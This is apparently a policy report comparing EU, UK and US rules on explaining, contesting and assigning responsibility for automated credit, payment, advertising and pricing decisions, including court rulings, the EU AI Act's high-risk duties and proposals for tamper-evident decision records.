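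The word "solely" is hard to apply when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. This happened in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes it as the first case on Article 22 to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

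In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as an automated decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation that only the bureau had, and the bureau would have owed her nothing under these rules.

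The ruling may not cover a bank that treats a score as one fact among several and sometimes lends despite a bad one, because that bank might not be drawing strongly on the score. Applicants seldom know how often a bank lends despite a bad score, so they may need its records just to establish which rules apply.

### What the explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

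The Court held that the firm must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. The Court suggested that a firm might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

In the points example, the lender could tell the applicant that using 40% of her card limit instead of 80% would have earned her 22 more points, taking her from 180 to 202 and over the pass mark. Neither list of reasons gives her a target like this. But the lender chooses which change to describe, and it could truthfully tell her to wait five years for a longer credit history, which is much less useful. The pass mark may also rise before she reapplies.

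Dun & Bradstreet had argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A person who doubts a firm's claim of secrecy can have the authority or a court check it, but may first have to file a complaint or sue.

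### The new European and British rules

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes further for borrowers. If a lender's assessment of an application involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation, give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply whether or not the software acted alone, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve the software's refusals.

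A lender that refuses an application must also promptly notify the consumer, tell her if it used automated processing, and explain how she can contest the result. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" agreements, but not mortgages. It also bars lenders from using data from social networks to assess whether someone can repay. Borrowers rely mainly on the national laws that implement the directive, so they can have less protection if their country implements it late or poorly.

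By contrast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22's general restriction on fully automated decisions with a general permission. A firm can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, provided it tells the person, lets them make their case, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

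For a refused loan, Article 22 and the British rules may differ little in practice, since a lender in the EU could often use the contract exception and would have to provide much the same safeguards. The difference is larger for a firm that has no contract with the person, such as a company that scores people for fraud. In the EU, such a firm generally needs consent or a specific law, while in the UK it may be able to rely on its own legitimate interests.

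### California and Colorado

New rules in both states take effect on 1 January 2027. They would treat a lender differently if an employee reads the score and then refuses the loan.

California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a case in which a person understands the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Colorado's law can still apply to such a case, because it covers software that materially influences a decision. Under the state's adopted rules, a score can count as a material influence even if the person responsible only reviews it, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains for hiring.

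In California, a business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the software and describe what will happen if they opt out. Afterwards, they can ask what the software produced in their case and how it reached that result. The business must generally offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

These rules probably matter less for refused loans than Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules On Implicit Bias Risks & Cyber Security Audits* implies when it describes them as particularly significant for financial companies. The California privacy law behind the rules exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan.

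Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, expressly includes lending. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the firm must describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and request human review. She can correct the income used to calculate her score but can't demand a correction of the score itself, so she also needs the lender to reconsider her application with the corrected income.

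The firm must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the rules adopted on 19 November 2026, that depends on factors such as the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. A firm that declines must support its position with specific evidence. It would struggle to argue that an hour of an employee's time is too expensive when the refused credit is a mortgage, but could more easily argue this when it is $100.

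A firm in Colorado can also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the consumer it is doing so. If the consumer disputes the trade secret claim, the firm doesn't automatically have to show the information to a court or regulator, whereas a firm in the EU does after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

| Rules | When they apply | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | A lender refuses credit, with or without software | The main reasons, the credit score used and correction of the credit file |
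| GDPR | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | An explanation and, usually, human intervention |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Software helps to assess a consumer loan | An explanation and a review by the lender |
| UK Act | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a way to contest |
| California | Software substantially replaces a person | Notice, access to the output, and an opt-out or human appeal |
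| Colorado | Software materially influences a decision | A description, data correction and review if commercially reasonable |

### Who enforces Colorado's rights?

In Colorado, someone whose request for review goes unanswered can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and he must usually give the firm 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible. Firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that grace period. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

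His office has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber objected that this promise doesn't bind the office, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the new duties. Businesses can fairly complain that it is hard to plan for rules that arrive weeks before they take effect. But the office is unlikely to consider a firm's failure to reply to a single applicant egregious.

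A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay enforcement further. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December 2026, to ask a federal court to block the law, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it might not. Under an earlier court order, the attorney general can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). If the ruling came in March, a firm that ignored a person's request for review in January could escape enforcement even if xAI lost.

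### Card payments and prices

A customer whose card is declined has few rights to an explanation in the US. Regulation B generally does not count a refused transaction at the till as adverse action. But a card issuer that closes an account because the customer has moved out of its area must send a notice, unless the credit agreement expressly allowed closure for that reason, according to an example in the official commentary reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*. Colorado's law excludes activities relating to technology for fraud prevention.

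EU payment law gives the customer slightly more. Under the second Payment Services Directive, the bank must tell her when it refuses a payment order and, if possible, explain why and how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal, unless another law forbids this. To use Article 22 of the GDPR, she would also have to show that the decision seriously affected her, which is difficult for a declined lunch payment and easier for a blocked account. Confirming the payment by text message is likely to help her sooner than any of these rights.

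A bank has a good reason to be vague about its fraud rules, because a thief who knew that payments below 480 pass without a check would make payments of 479. The bank could still tell a customer that it suspects fraud and explain how she can prove her identity, without revealing the threshold.

Rights over prices are narrower still. Colorado's law covers a worse price only if it is likely to limit someone's access to something the law protects, such as housing, a loan or insurance. California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny such services, according to Zweifel-Keegan. A shopper who pays $20 for a lamp when others pay $15 has no right to a review in either state. Some laws require sellers to tell shoppers when a price is personalised, but they don't give shoppers a right to appeal it.

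Drivers have had more success in the Netherlands. Biber reports that in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated several processes at Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including price calculation, fraud scores and the deactivation of accounts. The drivers depended on the platforms for their income, so they could show that a decision affected them significantly more easily than could a passenger who paid €2 too much for one trip.

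### The advertisement nobody saw

Someone who was never shown a job advertisement has no event to complain about. Colorado's law and California's rules both exclude advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users see the main reasons they were shown an advertisement, but that explanation is attached to the advertisement, so people who weren't shown it can't get the explanation.

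A right to ask about missing advertisements wouldn't solve this problem. Nearly all the advertisements that Meta could show a user lose each auction, so a complete list of the losers would be useless, and a single loss would not show that anything had gone wrong.

The effect on appeals is a matter of simple multiplication. The number of wrong decisions that appeals correct is

wrong decisions × share of people who know × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

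Suppose 1,000 applicants are wrongly refused loans, 90% of them realise that something is wrong, 10% of those appeal and half of those win. Appeals then correct 45 of the 1,000 decisions. If only 1% realise, as might happen with an advertisement, and the other rates stay the same, appeals correct one wrong decision in 2,000. Even if every appeal succeeded, they would correct only one in 1,000.

### How often do people appeal, and do they win?

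The available figures come mostly from neighbouring fields, such as health insurance. The research organisation KFF found that US patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of the treatment refusals that private Medicare plans issued in 2023, and that the plans reversed about 82% of the refusals appealed. People and software both take part in such decisions, so these figures are not error rates for automated systems.

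Together, these figures mean that appeals overturned just under 10% of all refusals. The 88% of refusals that nobody appealed probably included many mistakes too, but we can't assume that 82% of them were wrong, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A high success rate can therefore be evidence that appeals are worth making, but it doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong.

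Credit reports offer evidence closer to lending. For a 2012 report to Congress, the FTC had about 1,000 consumers check their credit reports with expert help. About one in four found and disputed an error that might matter. Most of them, about one in five of all participants, got a report changed. For about one in twenty participants, the correction raised their credit score enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The study is old, and people without expert help might find fewer errors.

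A dispute over a fact is easier to win than one over a prediction. An applicant can use a bank statement to prove that her payment arrived on time, but if a lender puts her risk of default at 15%, she can't prove that she would have been among the 85 in 100 similar applicants expected to repay.

Colorado's new law may not produce better figures. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the actions he has filed and the chances he has given firms to fix violations, but he does not have to report how many people asked for human review or how many decisions changed.

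### Getting money back

A successful appeal usually gets the applicant the loan but no compensation for the delay. She can normally recover money only if she shows that the lender broke the law, and a mistaken prediction made in good faith is not illegal.

Suppose a wrongful refusal makes somebody borrow $10,000 for three years at 18% interest instead of 12%. Her monthly payment rises from about $332 to $362, which adds roughly $1,060 over the whole loan. A few hours of a lawyer's time could easily cost more than that.

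The Equal Credit Opportunity Act partly addresses this by letting applicants who win in court recover their losses and legal costs, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. An applicant can sue over discrimination or a defective notice. But she is unlikely to discover discrimination from her own notice, and a notice with accurate reasons gives her no claim even if the model was wrong about her.

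The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that a breach alone is not enough. A loan applicant who received a poor explanation would have to prove that it harmed her. If the lender would have refused her anyway, she may have little to claim beyond the distress of not knowing why.

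## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

Several companies usually contribute to the refusal of a loan, and most of them may have done their jobs correctly. In the earlier example, a single missed payment raised an applicant's estimated risk of default above the lender's cut-off. Suppose she never missed that payment and her card company reported it by mistake. The credit bureau recorded what it received, the model weighed the record as its developers intended, and the lender applied its usual cut-off.

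### From the card company to the boardroom

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau must follow reasonable procedures to keep its files as accurate as possible, and it normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. The card company must also investigate once the bureau forwards the dispute. The applicant can sue the card company for failing to investigate, but generally not for the original mistake.

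The companies that supply scores and models owe the applicant much less. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), lenders refused a couple a mortgage after underwriting software licensed from the mortgage company Fannie Mae wrongly treated an earlier sale of the couple's home as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders used its software to assemble the couple's information themselves. The couple therefore had no claim against Fannie Mae under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

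A lender that buys a model has the same legal duties as one that builds its own. It must not discriminate, and if it refuses an applicant, its letter must give the real reasons, even if the vendor keeps the model secret. US bank regulators wrote in 2023 that using an outside supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility to obey the law. A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the lender, but the lender's duties to the applicant stay the same.

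A lender's senior managers approve the cut-off and the purchase of the lending model. In the US, penalties for a bad model usually fall on the company instead of on those managers.

### When does a technology firm count as a creditor?

The US ban on credit discrimination applies to creditors. Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including setting the terms. A vendor that sells a score and leaves the decision to the bank probably isn't a creditor. A platform that runs the model, sets the interest rate and approves loans under a bank's name may well be one. A website that only refers applicants to lenders counts as a creditor for the rules against discrimination, but it doesn't have to send refusal notices.

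A firm can be a creditor without meeting the borrower. Ally Financial funded car loans that dealers arranged, and the dealers could add a mark-up to Ally's interest rate. The CFPB and the Justice Department treated Ally as a creditor and alleged that more than 235,000 minority borrowers had paid higher mark-ups because of their race or national origin. Ally settled for $98 million in 2013. Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on such loans in 2018 but did not change the definition of a creditor.

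A vendor that isn't a creditor may escape fair-lending examinations because it makes no lending decisions. Federal regulators can examine some companies that provide services to banks, but that power doesn't require a vendor to look for a less discriminatory model.

This matters most when many small lenders use one model. Suppose 50 lenders buy the same model and use the same cut-off, and each has 40 applicants in a protected group and 40 in the comparison group. If the model approves 45% of one group and 60% of the other, the gap at a single lender is about 1.4 times its standard error, so an examiner could not rule out chance. Pooled across all 50 lenders, the gap is more than nine times its standard error. Even the vendor, the obvious place to look for the problem, may not receive the lenders' results.

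### Responsibility for an advertisement or a price

An advertiser is responsible for the audience it requests. Katyal's 2019 law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union that Facebook had let employers show job advertisements only to men. An investigator could find that choice in the employer's settings. Platforms now choose much of the audience themselves, so an employer can request everybody and still reach mostly men.

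A US platform can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating it as the publisher of material that others supply. Whether this protects the platform's own choice of who sees that material is disputed, and the Justice Department's case against Meta was settled without a ruling on that question. On the open web, the exchange or a bidding firm could also be responsible. Meta's paused plan to make advertisers "solely responsible" for its AI edits would have allocated costs between Meta and its customers, but could not have bound a regulator or a user who was harmed.

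A shop is responsible for the prices it charges, whoever wrote the software. New York's disclosure law, for example, applies to the seller. The software vendor faces more legal risk when it connects competitors, as RealPage allegedly did. A vendor that helps one shop personalise its prices bears little responsibility unless it misuses data or misleads someone.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses for software that isn't part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes this list as exhaustive. The table draws on both the Act and these guidelines, which the Commission issued for consultation and may still change.

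| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage or ordinary consumer loan | Yes |
| Produces a credit score that a bureau sells to lenders or landlords | Yes |
| Mainly detects financial fraud | No |
| Sets an interest rate, separately from the credit assessment | No |
| Assesses credit and sets the rate in one process | Yes |
| Prices life or health insurance | Yes |
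| Places targeted job advertisements | Yes |
| Chooses ordinary product advertisements | No |
| Sets shop prices or fares | No |

Job advertisements are on the list because the Act treats them as part of recruitment. A general advertising system that also delivers job advertisements is harder to classify, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. For AI inside the largest platforms, regulators are to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

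The fraud exception covers systems that can do serious harm. If a model wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged, she can lose the loan, just as she could if it overestimated her risk of default. Under the draft, a system whose main purpose is fraud detection stays outside this category even if a lender uses its output in a credit assessment.

The line between scoring and pricing may also encourage lenders to use a separate system for each. The Commission anticipates this by treating linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. But it also says that a separate pricing system is outside the category even if it uses data from the credit assessment. A lender could plausibly rely on the second passage. The score would then still be regulated, but the step that used it to set an excessive interest rate would not.

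Under the AI Act, a lender can't avoid the high-risk category by having an employee approve each refusal, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) argues that a token reviewer is enough to remove a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, and the AI Act answers part of that criticism. The Act also covers the bureau's score whether or not the lender "draws strongly" on it, which is the test in the SCHUFA ruling.

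### What providers and lenders will owe

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model is both. Popescu Ljungholm objects that the heaviest duties fall on providers, although deployers affect people more directly.

Providers must design a high-risk system to record events automatically and to let a person understand, override and stop it. They must also examine their data for likely biases and try to correct them. Popescu Ljungholm points out that the Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use. One lender could compare approval rates and another prediction errors, and both could claim to have tested for bias.

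According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it operates, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people affected. The EU AI Act doesn't require an employee to approve each loan, so a lender can have a person supervise the system and still refuse applicants automatically. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. A deployer should be able to name the reviewer and show what authority she has, what prompts her to intervene and what she did when the system behaved abnormally.

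Six months is a short time to keep the log of a loan decision. A borrower may default a year after approval, and a refused applicant may not suspect discrimination until she meets others with the same experience. Other laws can require lenders to keep records longer. US lenders, for example, generally have to keep consumer loan applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

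As a further concession, banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. This saves them from running two similar programmes, but those rules exist largely to keep banks sound, not to protect applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a lender to assess how a credit-scoring system will affect fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them and what the lender will do if it does. The lender must also update the assessment when circumstances change, according to the law firm Freshfields. The 2026 amendment to the Act lets lenders reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

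The same European Union amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strengthens duties along the supply chain. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If a lender changes another company's system so much that the lender becomes its provider, the original company must disclose known limitations and allow access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

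For most of these duties, a company that breaks one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Failing to do a rights assessment isn't on the Act's list of breaches that carry this fine, so the penalty for that will depend largely on national law.

### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were due to apply to credit assessment systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review notes.

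The EU had two good reasons for some delay. The technical standards were late, so a lender might pay for one method of testing and record-keeping and then have to replace it. Many countries also had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, so careful firms would bear the cost of complying while careless ones faced little risk.

The case against the delay is that lenders have known the main duties since 2024 and could have started without the standards, which only offer one way of complying. Meanwhile, applicants have less protection. The GDPR and the new Consumer Credit Directive still help a person who challenges her own refusal, but neither requires a lender to check all its decisions for discriminatory patterns before anyone complains. The amendment lets firms process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but the AI Act doesn't require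 developers of credit models to look for it until December 2027.

The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The Act will cover a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also applies to new copies of the same model, so a vendor could launch a credit model in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the new duties.

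Drift limits this advantage, because a lender eventually has to update its model. But the exemption could last far longer than the 16 months if retraining the same model on newer data doesn't count as a significant change in design. The exemption is also harder to justify than the delay, because late standards are no reason to exempt a model after the standards arrive.

### Five ways to make a firm answer

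A duty has little effect unless someone can discover a breach and act on it. The table compares five ways to arrange this and gives one result for each.

| Method | What starts an inquiry | Who sees the firm's data | Possible consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine examination | The regulator's schedule | Examiners, in confidence | Private instruction or public penalty | Ally settled for $98 million |
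| Complaint or lawsuit | Somebody suspects harm | The parties and the court, if the case gets far enough | Compensation, penalty or court order | Landlords settled renters' claims over RealPage for $218 million |
| Mandatory disclosure | A missing or false disclosure | Everybody, but only the data the law lists | Fine | The EU fined X €120 million, partly over its advertising library |
| Outside audit | A law, contract or settlement | The auditor | Depends on who can act on the report | Meta met its housing-advertisement targets |
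| Managers' liability | A serious failure | The regulator | Fine or ban for the manager | A former TSB executive paid £81,620 |

Examination works well for errors that victims can't see, because nobody has to complain first. US compliance staff have said they fear examinations more than lawsuits. But the public seldom learns what examiners find, and a government can weaken the whole system by telling examiners to stop looking for a problem, as US federal agencies have done with disparate impact. Popescu Ljungholm adds that European authorities lack the staff and training for technical audits.

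Lawsuits depend less on a government's priorities, and a court can force a company to hand over records. They work better for rents than for job advertisements that people never saw, since tenants at least know what they paid. Many cases begin with information from inside a company. Katyal argues for stronger whistleblower protection because companies can use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their algorithms. The public learned of Meta's 95% fraud threshold from leaked documents.

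Disclosure is cheap, and it lets researchers look for problems that no regulator has considered. But it fails when the law requires the wrong data, as with advertising libraries that don't have to show the race of an ad's audience.

An audit can go deeper, but its value depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. Guidehouse, for instance, worked from totals that Meta supplied. An auditor who can't publish the findings or report them to a regulator has little power if the firm ignores them.

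The UK gives the clearest example of managers' liability. Banks there must assign responsibility for important areas to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent failures. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and left many unable to use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, for not ensuring that the bank properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. Regulators also fined TSB £48.65 million.

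The case shows that a manager can't always escape responsibility by blaming a vendor. With lending models, though, personal liability could lead managers who fear punishment for bad loans to refuse more applicants, and wrongful refusals leave almost no record. Managers would also have to be liable for failing to look for wrongful refusals.

The EU's amendment offers one way to combine these methods. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights will be able to get documentation about an AI system through the authority that supervises it. They could use it to investigate patterns that an individual applicant could not see.

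### Can a tamper-evident record prove that a decision was right?

All five methods depend on reliable records, and a firm under investigation has a reason to alter them. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a signed record of each credit decision, containing the applicant's data, the prediction, the reasons and the version of the lender's policy.

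Software calculates a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit. It combines the hashes in groups of 32, combines the results in the same way, and continues until one hash represents the whole batch. The lender signs that final hash and links it to the one before. For 10,000 records this takes three levels. An auditor can check that a particular record belongs to the batch with at most 93 other hashes, without seeing anybody else's application. (The paper gives the number as three, which seems to count levels instead of hashes.)

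The prototype produced 4,120 records a second. At that speed, it would take under two and a half minutes to cover the 574,089 loans that Upstart reported for the third quarter, but it would need to be about 17 times faster to keep up with Mastercard's busiest periods.

Such a record can show that the lender didn't change its account afterwards, but not that the account was true. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume an honest issuer, but a dishonest lender could sign false data or leave some decisions out. If a regulator received the final hash every day, the lender could no longer replace a whole batch unnoticed, although it could still falsify a record before signing it.

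The proposal also tries to measure discrimination. The lender publishes a diagram of how the applicant's characteristics affect the decision and marks the unacceptable routes, such as a direct effect of sex. Software then estimates how many decisions would change if only those routes were altered.

Researchers built direct discrimination against women into a model, which then approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women in a test on invented applicants. With the correct diagram, the measure of discrimination was 43%. When the researchers left the direct effect of sex out of the diagram, it fell to 1.2%, the same as in the version without built-in discrimination. A lender could therefore make a discriminatory model look acceptable by publishing the wrong diagram, and all the signatures would still be valid.

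Simply comparing approval rates would have exposed the problem, since dividing one by the other (16.3 / 45.0) gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.36. But the version without built-in discrimination also fell just below the common benchmark of 0.80, with a ratio of 0.79. The diagram is meant to distinguish these cases, but it does so only if someone independent checks it.

Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that a log may let an investigator reproduce a decision without letting her judge whether it was appropriate. In his example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75, and it later proves fraudulent. To learn what went wrong, the investigator needs to know why the firm chose 0.75 and whether that suited this type of payment. He adds that a record of a human override can't by itself show whether the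 person thought about the case or merely clicked a button. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these ideas on real firms.

Decision records would probably help most with prices. A signed record of what two buyers paid at the same moment, and which data the software used, could settle whether a price was tailored to the buyer. When a lender refuses a loan, the record could show that the lender relied on a missed payment that never happened, but even a perfect record couldn't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

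### The three sectors compared

The table applies the four conditions for effective oversight to each sector as the law stands in late 2026.

| | Banking | Advertising | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone observe the error? | Customers notice refusals, but lenders rarely learn which were wrong | Platforms can measure skew and outsiders can test for it, but people can't see what they missed | Sellers can compare their prices, and outsiders can run matched tests |
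| Must someone look for it? | US accuracy guidance is optional and federal discrimination checks have shrunk; the EU's duties for credit models start in December 2027 | The largest platforms must assess risks in the EU; the US has no general duty | Rarely, beyond a few settlements and investigations |
| Can the affected person contest it? | Often for a loan, seldom for a declined card payment | Hardly ever, if she never saw the advertisement | She can shop elsewhere, but usually has no right to a review |
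| Is someone accountable? | The lender, even if it bought the model | The advertiser for its targeting; the platform's liability for delivery is partly unsettled | The seller for unlawful or undisclosed pricing, and a vendor that helps competitors collude |
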